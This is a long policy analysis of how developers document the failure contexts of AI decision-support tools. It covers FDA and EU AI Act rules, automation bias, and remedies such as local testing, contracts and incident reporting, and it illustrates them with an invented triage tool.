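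People may have ignored the attributes because they had no time, could not find them, or got nothing useful from the entries. Only the last reason concerns the quality of the documentation, and view counts do not show which reason applied.

The descriptions may have been poor. ONC set no minimum standard for them, and the audit of 35 record-software developers found that the public risk summaries required by the same rule were often incomplete. The attributes were separate documents that customers saw inside the software, so they may have been better or worse than the summaries.

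In 16 interviews, Mingels and colleagues (2026) found that documentation described a system's limits vaguely and did little to make them stand out. AI experts admitted that they struggle to write about limits. So few interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they fit other researchers' findings that developers often do not know where their systems fail or how to measure those failures.

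Vague entries could easily make readers give up on failure documentation for good, including the useful entries that other developers write. Suppose a committee opens the attributes for its first three tools and finds, each time, only that accuracy may vary with the patient population. It cannot act on that, so it might reasonably leave the fourth unopened. If the fourth is the triage tool, the committee will miss its precise warning about beta-blockers.

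The right remedy depends on why the entries went unused. If they were too vague, ONC could have required error rates for named groups of patients and had someone check them. If clinicians were too busy to read them, ONC could have directed the attributes to committees and required only the most serious warnings on screen. Removing the requirement makes most sense if even good entries, shown to the right people, would have changed nothing, and neither side produced evidence on whether they would have.

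A hospital could gather some evidence, at little expense, on whether failure documentation affects its committee's decisions. It could take ten tools it already uses and give the committee the existing attributes for five, chosen at random. For the other five, it would add error rates from its own patients and list first the context where each tool performs worst. After six months, it could count how many tools in each group the committee had restricted, queried or added a notice to. Ten tools would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

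Developers may keep the attributes in their software after 28 December, since the rule does not require them to delete anything. Readers will then have to check the dates, because an entry that a developer wrote in 2024 and no longer maintains could stay on the screen through several updates of the tool. A committee that relied on it might restrict the tool for a fault the developer had since fixed, or trust it with patients for whom it had become worse. The Legal 500 reports that ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, HTI-6, and expects that a proposal could appear before the end of 2026. It is still unclear whether HTI-6 would include any new duty to disclose.

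## When does advice support judgement rather than replace it?

A person who receives advice keeps the decision only if they can depart from the advice and have some good way of choosing when to do so. A working test has four parts:

- Evidence: the user knows something about the case that did not come from the system.
- Time: the user can weigh that evidence before acting.
- Authority: the user can depart from the advice without a penalty that would deter a reasonable person.
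- Knowledge: the user can tell when a departure is likely to be right.

Failure documentation can supply only the knowledge. The deployer largely controls the other three, through staffing, workload and rules.

### What happens when one part is missing

Suppose the nurse with the invented triage tool has five minutes to examine each patient and may overrule the tool, but has seen only the 90% accuracy figure. She doesn't know when she should disagree with the tool, so she may follow it for patients on beta-blockers and override it where it is right. Examining patients can partly make up for this, since a grey, sweating patient is reason enough to doubt the tool when it raises no flag. Her examination won't help much if the only unusual sign is a pulse that should have risen and hasn't.

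Now suppose she has read a precise warning about beta-blockers but lacks something else.

| Missing | Her situation | What she can do with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She works remotely and sees only the tool's inputs and the medication list | Tell that the advice is unreliable, but not whether it is wrong for this patient |
| Time | She has 20 seconds per patient | Very little, unless the warning appears by itself and tells her what to do |
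| Authority | Her manager treats every override as a mistake to explain | Recognise the cases to override, and mostly leave them alone |

The warning is still somewhat useful to the remote nurse, because she can ask a colleague at the bedside to examine every patient on beta-blockers. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Automation complacency*. A discharge-planning algorithm might send home a patient who cannot walk on level ground, even though it has no data on the stairs to the patient's front door and bedroom. A nurse who has talked to the patient may know about the stairs, but a reviewer who sees only the medical record does not. If a note said that the algorithm ignores housing, the reviewer would know to ask about the patient's home but would still need someone else to provide the answer.

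Better documentation may change nothing when users lack the authority to depart from a system's advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many did not think the tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. The article also describes doctors who want to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that advises on prescribing, but who risk being known as "overprescribers" and possibly losing their licences if they do. Documenting where these tools fail would mostly confirm what such users already suspect.

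### The FDA's independent-review criterion

US law contains a version of this test. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

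The FDA (2026) explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible. To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- the intended use, users and patients
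- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language
- the data behind it, so that professionals can judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups with "untested or highly variable algorithm performance"
- for each patient, anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs

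In the fifth item, the FDA comes close to asking developers to describe where their systems fail. It also wants them to put the information that matters most for the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader.

A developer that leaves such information out can lose the exemption. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the labelling states its purpose, users and patients. The software is still a device, because the professional cannot see which inputs it uses, how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which variables led to the recommendation. The risk of losing the exemption gives developers a commercial reason to disclose this information even if buyers would not notice its absence, and that reason will outlast the certification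 rule on source attributes.

But a user may be able to review the basis of a recommendation without being able to tell when it is wrong. The triage tool's developer could list age, complaint and vital signs as inputs, and describe the tool's data and 90% accuracy, without mentioning beta-blockers. A nurse could then confirm that the tool had the correct pulse and still not realise that the pulse was misleading. A pharmacist might spot the problem by noticing that medication is not among the inputs listed.

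The triage tool would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the last criterion. It considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device in the FDA's view, although Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. The FDA argues that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single conference paper from 2004. The experiment with pathologists only partly supports this, since a countdown increased their reliance on the AI but not how often it misled them.

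The January guidance also relaxed the 2022 rule that software giving a single recommendation instead of several options was a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. A law firm's comparison on Mondaq points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. The change may carry some risk, because according to research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of just supporting analysis. However, a developer that added implausible options to avoid regulation under the earlier rule would have done little to support users' judgement.

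### Can a developer avoid scrutiny by calling a product "support"?

A product such as a sepsis alarm is not exempt from regulation just because it is labelled "decision support". The FDA looks at what the software analyses, what it produces and how quickly the user must act. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory warns in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* that intended use and marketing still determine much of the regulatory risk.

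Janhonen and colleagues argue that vendors may sell a tool as decision support while clinicians under pressure to be productive use it for "decision substitution". They argue that a tool substitutes for the decision, whatever the vendor calls it, if nobody could assess the factors behind its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. Substitution also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

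The exemption does not require anyone to measure whether professionals can review the advice adequately. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in March, includes a question about what evidence would show this. An official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations on usability tests, though it might ask for test results if it doubted that a product met the criterion. The same official said that software built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review. Developers can ask the FDA to classify a product, but the officials presented this as optional.

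A developer could therefore supply all the recommended information, sell the tool to a hospital whose doctors have no time to read it, and remain exempt as long as the intended use was not urgent. The FDA's criterion addresses the time and some of the knowledge a professional needs to judge the tool's advice. It barely addresses whether they have evidence of their own, and it leaves the hospital to decide how much authority they have. Losing the exemption would not guarantee good documentation either, because few public summaries of FDA-cleared devices mention any error or harm.

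### Weak and strong automation bias

When a user follows wrong advice, the fair response depends partly on what the user did with the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias "weak" when the user follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and "strong" when the user has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with reasonable effort, recognise that it contradicts the system.

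Weak bias implies negligence, because the user should have looked, while strong bias implies deference, because the user treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own. Jovchevski and colleagues consider deference a separate moral failure in high-stakes decisions. An organisation keeps a person in the process so that somebody answers for the decision with reasons about the case, and the system's general reliability is not such a reason.

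The table below applies the distinction to the nurse. In every row, the tool has not flagged a seriously ill patient, and the nurse sends the patient to the waiting room.

| What happened | Kind of error | Who is most open to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is grey and sweating, and the nurse looks only at the screen | Weak bias | The nurse, for negligence |
| She sees that the patient is grey and sweating, but trusts the tool more | Strong bias | The nurse, for deferring, and whoever taught her to |
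| The patient takes beta-blockers and looks well, and nobody has warned her | No automation bias | The developer, if it knew or should have known |
| The same, but the warning is on page 40 of a manual she has had no time to read | Probably no automation bias | The developer and the hospital |
| The same, but the warning is on her screen and she ignores it | Weak or strong, depending on whether she read it | Mostly the nurse |

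A precise warning shifts some of the moral blame to the user, but only if the user has access to it. Moral blame does not determine who pays compensation.

The evidence is thinner for strong bias than for weak bias. For weak bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no decision support, and the students had checked less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. For strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite the experiment with pathologists. But the unaided and aided rounds were two weeks apart, so some of the pathologists may not have formed a fresh judgement before they looked at the AI's, which would make the bias weak.

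In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, players first judged how likely their partner was to cooperate. Among players who thought it very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Players who followed the AI advice set aside a judgement they had just recorded, although they did so in a game rather than at work.

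Jovchevski and colleagues also consider the objection that it is rational for an unsure person to defer to a usually reliable system. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data under-represent people who do gig work, but follows the rating anyway because the system has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this deference biased, despite the officer's lack of confidence, because the officer had a good reason not to trust the system in this case.

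The example works because the officer knows of a situation where the system is likely to fail. If the officer didn't know this, deferring to a system with a good record would look reasonable, even if the decision turned out to be wrong. Documenting where a system fails can therefore change whether deferring to it counts as sensible or biased.

One remedy Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is to build "defeaters" into the software. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind the advice, such as a notice that this patient's pulse is unreliable because of beta-blockers. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as a blood test that suggests sepsis. They prefer the rebutting kind for countering automation bias. It gives the user evidence as well as a reason for doubt, but the developer must have such evidence to show. They accept that too many defeaters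 of either kind would overload users or teach them to click past the messages.

### Cars, aircraft and air defence

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares cases from outside medicine. Most of the systems can act as well as advise, so their users supervise more than they decide. The cases still help show how much difference it makes to tell people about the systems' limits.

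Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In the first fatal US crash, in 2016, the system failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He had received only a general warning. Kahn and colleagues do not report that Tesla had told drivers about the specific failure context, white vehicles against a bright sky.

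General warnings did not stop even well-informed people from relying on the system too much. A few weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had driven past motorway exits because he was busy with emails and calls, and admitted that this was "not a recommended use". Overreliance was also encouraged in other ways, since drivers needed no training and Tesla sold some features as "Full Self-Driving Capability". US regulators concluded that the design did not keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend inattentive drivers from using the system. Drivers did not have to read the written summary, and four months later regulators began investigating the remedy. Nobody seems to have tried documenting the contexts in which the system fails, so this case is not evidence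 for or against doing so.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the clearest example of why developers should explain their systems to users. Boeing added software called MCAS to help keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it classified the hazard. The pilots had authority and training, but lacked knowledge that Boeing could have given them. The software also departed from Boeing's usual approach, in which the pilot has the final say and the design follows pilots' past training, and the crews had little time to react. A better manual might have saved both aircraft, but the case can't prove this because these other factors were also present.

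Airbus gives its automation more power to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, although the system was warning them of the stall. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to a flood of alerts and raise the concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice. Because the crew could not use the warning they had, more documentation would probably have helped little without more practice and a clearer display.

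The closest comparison is between the two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, help to identify them, and can recommend an attack or carry one out automatically.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that training relied on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three aircrew. In some of the incidents, Patriot only recommended an attack on a misidentified aircraft, and a person confirmed it. Kahn and colleagues write that operators trusted the system without question. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper, write instead that operators noticed that some displays were wrong but complied anyway. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a description of where Patriot misidentified aircraft might have helped.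 If Jovchevski and colleagues are right, the operators already had reason to doubt the system, and the default mode, the drills and the shortage of time mattered more.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. The manual advised sending aircraft to look at the contact, but if time was short and the crew received no correct reply, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, which resolved the doubt in favour of attack.

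In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which used AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. This was the opposite of automation bias, and a general warning to distrust the system could have made it worse. The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show what that crew had read.

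This comparison cannot show whether documentation made either system safer. The two services differed in staffing, training and default settings, and a handful of incidents, with no count of how often each system faced a similar choice, is not enough to separate the effects.

### Advice on military targets

The current debate about military AI is largely about whether a person who approves a recommendation can do more than approve it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that this person may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may be too slow to intervene. They also describe a case where human review works. A system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a security officer checks the video and sees that he has no weapon. The officer can catch the error without knowing why the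 system made it, because the video is separate evidence and there is time to watch it.

Advice can support people's judgement only if they have time to check it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite press reports that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a name from Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have checked the names, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Commanders set the pace. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 names finishes in under six hours, while one who spends 20 minutes on each needs more than 330. A precise account of when the system misidentifies people would be of little use to an analyst with only 20 seconds per name.

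Wood and Rebera add that a system might correctly identify a lawful target and still miss reasons not to attack. They want armed forces to train people's practical judgement and intuition, which they believe no one can reduce to rules. They argue, in part, that somebody would probably have written these abilities as code if that were possible. This argument is weak because machine-learning systems acquire many abilities that nobody has written down as rules. Their practical point does not depend on it, though, because a commander may know things about a situation that no one has given the system.

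### Should people always follow a better system?

If a system is more accurate than its user in every context, departing from its advice will on average do harm. Supporters of this view can cite the study of laryngeal disease, where clinicians would have been right more often if they had always adopted the model's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree, accepting that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task they cannot check without unreasonable effort.

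The condition "in every context" is hard to meet, even for a tool that is more accurate than its user in every tested group. Suppose a new version of the triage tool is right for 95% of patients in each of those groups, and the nurse is right for 80%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 230 of every 1,000 patients, and the tool will be right about 190 of those, so she should usually defer to it. But suppose that in 20 of the disagreements she has very strong evidence that the tool lacks, such as a relative's account of an overdose, and that she is right in 18 of them. If she overrides the tool only in those 20, the number of right decisions rises from 950 to 966.

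A defender of the objection could answer that cases where the nurse has very strong evidence of her own are themselves a context, one in which the tool is worse. That is true, but it means the objection applies only where users have no useful evidence that the system lacks. This may be so for some narrow technical tasks, but it is rarely so for a nurse who can talk to the patient.

Nobody can test a tool in every context, and users who always follow it become less able to notice where it is worse than they are. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, warns that as AI takes over routine bone marrow samples, pathologists may lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. Keeping that skill takes time and means accepting some avoidable errors, so a hospital has to decide how much of it is worth keeping.

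Jovchevski and colleagues also make a moral reply, that people whose lives are at stake are owed a decision by someone who has considered their case. This argument is strongest when the decision is to kill. It is weaker for a patient with a suspicious scan, who may reasonably care more about an accurate reading than about having a person consider their case. If a system really is better in every respect that matters, having a doctor sign each result would add someone to blame but no judgement. A hospital could let such a system decide, provided that the hospital tells patients so and the developer tests the product, and takes responsibility for it, as one that makes decisions.

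## What would make developers document failures better?

Developers may leave a failure out of their documents because they benefit from staying silent, because a lawyer could use the admission in court, because nobody has found the failure, or because nobody reads the documents. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others, and developers can game most remedies.

### The EU AI Act

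The AI Act mainly addresses developers' incentive to leave out failures, since a developer that must describe them can no longer lawfully profit by omitting them. Article 13, as given by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Several of the required items concern failure, and the right-hand column shows what each might contain for the invented triage tool.

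| Required information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, and "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect it | 90% overall, but lower where more patients take beta-blockers |
| "Known or foreseeable" circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A very sick patient on beta-blockers may get no flag, and a rushed nurse may read this as an all-clear |
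| "When appropriate", performance for specific groups | Right for 54% of patients on beta-blockers |
| "When appropriate", details of the input, training and test data | How to measure the pulse, and how many test patients took beta-blockers |

The item on risks covers circumstances that are known "or" foreseeable, so a developer that had never tested its tool on patients taking beta-blockers might still have to mention them. Any pharmacist could foresee that these drugs would cause trouble for a tool that relies on the pulse. The item on accuracy covers circumstances that are known "and" foreseeable, so a developer might argue that it need not list any it has yet to discover. Developers will also be the first to judge when it is "appropriate" to report error rates for separate groups.

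The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Developers can build measures for this into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A nurse with this knowledge and formal authority could still have only 20 seconds per patient, which may be too little time to use them.

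Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of labour. Developers must enable awareness of automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that developers may simply notify users that the bias exists. Such a notice would be another blanket disclaimer. Developers might also cast doubt on every output to encourage users to overrule the system, which would harm people whenever the advice was right.

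The duty will also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that automation bias had occurred, but one wrong decision cannot prove it, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for complying with the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

Neither article applies yet, so nobody can measure its effect. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are finished, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

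Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, though developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage repairs. If the triage tool's developer added medication to its inputs in 2029, the change might count as significant and bring the whole product under the Act.

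Medical devices may never come under these two articles. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would keep them within the Act but no longer require them to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could reinstate some of these later. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to support removing overlapping requirements, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants the Commission to propose rules adapted to medical AI, and hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council of the EU.

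European device law separately requires instructions that include warnings about remaining risks, so medical developers would still have some duty to disclose. Annex III also lists emergency triage systems, so the invented tool might remain subject to Articles 13 and 14 even if other medical devices did not.

### Independent testing and local validation

Independent testing can reveal failures the developer doesn't know about. It also gives developers less to gain from staying silent about failures, because a hospital with its own measurements of a system's error rates depends less on what the developer chooses to tell it.

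Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases. A hospital could run the triage tool on new arrivals without showing nurses the result, then compare its flags with what the patients turned out to need. An emergency department with 40,000 patients a year would see 1,000 arrivals in nine days, including about 100 patients on beta-blockers. A rural department with 20 arrivals a day would need 50 days to see as many patients. If a clinician spent five minutes on each record checking whether the tool was right, the review would take about 83 hours.

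*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals use broadly trained tools but test them locally, adjust thresholds where necessary and keep monitoring the tools after installation. The American College of Radiology already offers AI-LAB, which lets departments evaluate models on their own data, and Assess-AI, which tracks how well algorithms perform in real use.

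Many hospitals do some testing. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, described by the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. About 960 hospitals, or four in ten of those surveyed, had therefore checked accuracy. ASTP (2025), as ONC then called itself, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of the users evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that had tested one model out of ten could still answer "yes" when asked whether it evaluated its models.

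*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that testing was less common at rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Patients there may differ most from those in a developer's data, so the conditions under which a system fails could go undiscovered longest at the hospitals least able to find them. Small hospitals could pool their cases or share one independent tester.

The Epic Sepsis Model case is the best evidence here that outside tests can find problems that a developer's figures do not show. But a test improves the documentation only if the results reach the developer and other customers. A hospital that finds the problem with beta-blockers and switches the tool off without telling them protects only its own patients.

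A developer could game independent testing by choosing hospitals with few difficult patients, commissioning several tests and publishing only the best, or advertising a product as "independently validated" when the test measured only overall accuracy. The tester can prevent much of this by publishing its test plan before seeing any results, including a date on which it will release the findings whatever the outcome.

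### Purchase contracts

A hospital can make information about failures a condition of the sale, so that the developer loses the customer if it refuses. A useful contract might require:

- error rates for groups that the hospital names, with the number of cases in each
- a list of relevant groups that the developer has not tested
- notice within 30 days when the developer learns of a new failure context
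- revised documentation with every new version of the software
- freedom for the hospital to share its own findings with other customers

The list of untested groups would make it harder for developers to hide a known failure by implying they never tested for it. In the earlier example with three triage tools, a developer that knew its tool was worth 30 could sell it for 52.50, because the hospital could not tell that developer from one that had never tested its tool. If both had to state in the contract whether they had tested, the first developer's tool would sell for 30 unless the developer lied, and the hospital could sue over the lie.

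The contract has to require particular tests as well as honest reporting of past ones, because a developer that must publish every result has less reason to test.

A hospital could make the update recommendations in CHAI's draft model card binding by writing them into its contract with a developer, which could otherwise ignore them. CHAI recommends a revised card, tied to the software's revision number, when somebody discovers a new risk or adverse event, when key metrics change significantly, or when the developer changes how it builds or trains the model. It also advises users to ask for an updated card every year.

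There is little evidence on how well such terms work. Suppliers often treated the AI FactSheet that US state and local governments use as marketing, and reviewers mainly checked that they had answered every question. A developer could meet a contract's wording with equally uninformative answers. It could also promise to report failures only "to the best of its knowledge", which would give it a reason not to look for them. Small hospitals have little power to insist on better terms unless they buy together. A contract also can't remove a developer's fear of lawsuits from injured patients, because they are not parties to it.

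### Incident reports

Users sometimes discover failures that no developer or tester anticipated. Their reports can help developers learn about these failures, but only if users feel safe reporting them and somebody looks for patterns across hospitals.

Aviation has a well-known system for reporting failures. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

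The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports. NASA staff remove the names, study the reports for hazards and alert organisations that can correct them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

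A similar body for decision support could collect reports from every hospital that uses a product. Suppose one emergency department uses the triage tool for 40,000 patients a year. The tool would be wrong for about 1,840 of the 4,000 patients on beta-blockers and 2,160 of the other 36,000. If staff reported one error in 100, the body would receive about 40 reports a year from this department, about 18 of them for patients on beta-blockers. If the form asked about medication, an analyst would notice that a tenth of patients accounted for nearly half of the reports.

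These reports could not establish an error rate, because nobody would know how many errors went unreported. The developer would need to run a proper test and then either add an entry to the documentation or explain in writing why none was needed. A regulator or contract would have to require this, because even in aviation NASA can only alert others to a hazard, not order them to fix it.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but a nurse may never learn that a patient she sent to the waiting room became critically ill on another ward. Confidentiality also protects the developer less than it protects the person who reports. A pattern of reports makes the developer aware of a problem, so its legal exposure may grow. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is unclear how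 much the reporting system contributed.

Developers can game incident reporting most easily when they run it themselves. CHAI's template has a space for a contact for reporting issues, and Aidoc's sample card gives an employee's email address and phone number. Users can get help this way, but a developer could answer 18 similar complaints separately, classify each as user error and never tell its customers that others had reported similar problems. An independent body would prevent this by counting the complaints together.

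### Limits built into the software

Developers can make some warnings unnecessary by having the software withhold advice when that advice would be unreliable. This is the most direct remedy for unread documents, because a nurse does not have to read or remember a manual. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that developers define how a system handles inputs outside its validated conditions, including when it should give no answer or pass the case to a person.

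Epic could apply this to the second version of its sepsis model. Epic already advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so the software could hide the score until the count arrives. The triage tool could similarly check the medication list and replace its flag with "No advice: patient takes a beta-blocker".

The benefit depends on whether the tool can detect the condition. Suppose the medication list identifies 70 of the 100 patients on beta-blockers. The nurse judges those 70 herself and is right for 56, but follows the tool for the other 30 and is right for about 16. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%, instead of the 92.6% she would reach if the tool detected all 100. She might also trust the tool more when it gives advice, as participants did with the hotel reviews, and so be less alert with the 30 patients it missed. The tool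 could reduce this risk by prompting her about beta-blockers whenever the list is missing.

Blocking the tool's advice makes sense for patients on beta-blockers because the nurse is right for 80% of them and the tool for 54%. Blocking would do harm in a group where the tool was right for 70% and the nurse for 60%, even though 70% is well below the tool's average. In that group, the nurse needs the advice, along with a warning that it is less accurate than usual.

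The block also lets the developer improve its figures without improving the tool. If the software withholds advice from all 100 patients on beta-blockers, its accuracy on the remaining 900 is 94%, and the developer can advertise 94% instead of 90%. It then has less commercial reason to make the tool work for the excluded patients. A developer that withholds advice should therefore publish how often it does so and for whom.

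### Shared templates and public grades

A shared template makes omissions easier to see, because a buyer can compare the same field on two products and notice that one is blank. Suppliers then gain less by leaving out failures, but only if the template's questions are precise and someone checks the answers. The source attributes required for US certification also had standard fields, and suppliers could still fill them with generalities.

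CHAI's template is precise about fairness tests, asking developers to describe what they did and did not consider, and why, which could reveal untested groups. It is vaguer elsewhere. The instructions for "Known biases or ethical considerations" repeat the request made under out-of-scope uses almost word for word, and the template has no field for an error rate in a named failure context. On its sample card, Aidoc filled the out-of-scope field with a statement that the product is only for workflow triage by trained specialists, which would not help a hospital recognise a scan that the software is likely to misread.

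Restaurant hygiene grades show the effects a simple, compulsory format can have. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grade cards in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later disputed the effect on illness, attributing much of the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak. Compulsory grades may therefore have changed what restaurants and customers did without preventing much illness.

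A single grade also suits restaurants better than decision-support systems. Everyone who eats at a restaurant with a dirty kitchen faces much the same risk, but a triage tool graded A for 90% accuracy would still be wrong for nearly half of the patients on beta-blockers.

Public hospital report cards had a more serious side effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their results by avoiding the riskiest cases. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that the report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes, particularly for sicker ones.

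A developer graded on accuracy could raise its score by declaring difficult patients out of scope. To discourage this, a template should require the developer to count the excluded patients and report any results it has for them. A regulator could also grade developers on how thoroughly they tested, so that a developer that found four contexts where its system fails would not be rated below one that had not checked.

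### A specimen entry

A template could have a separate entry for each failure context. The table shows an example entry for the invented triage tool. It also breaks down the 46 errors by type, using invented figures, because a missed emergency matters more than a false alarm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Adults who take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart |
| Error rate | Wrong for 46 of 100 patients (95% confidence interval 36% to 56%), compared with 54 of 900 others (6%) |
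| Kinds of error | Missed 12 of 20 urgent patients (36% to 81%) and flagged 34 of 80 non-urgent ones (32% to 54%) |
| How to recognise it | The medication list includes a beta-blocker; most have names ending in "-olol". If there is no list, ask the patient or a relative. |
| What to do instead | Disregard the tool, whether or not it raises a flag. Assess the patient yourself, and do not take a normal pulse as reassurance. |
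| Date last tested | 14 September 2026, version 3.2, on 1,000 arrivals at two hospitals |
| Not yet tested | Children, and patients on other drugs that slow the heart |

A purchasing committee needs the whole entry, but the nurse needs only the condition and the instruction on her screen. The interval for missed emergencies is wide because only 20 patients needed urgent care, but even at its lower end, the tool misses more than a third of emergencies. The developer should issue the warning now and narrow the interval later. The last field is there so that nobody takes the absence of other warnings as evidence that the tool is safe everywhere else.

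Even this format can hide a failure if the developer defines the condition too broadly. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients take regular medicines, including the 100 on beta-blockers, and the tool is wrong for 6% of the other 300. An entry for "patients on regular medicines" would accurately list 64 errors in 400 patients, or 16%. A hospital can guard against this by asking for results by type of drug.

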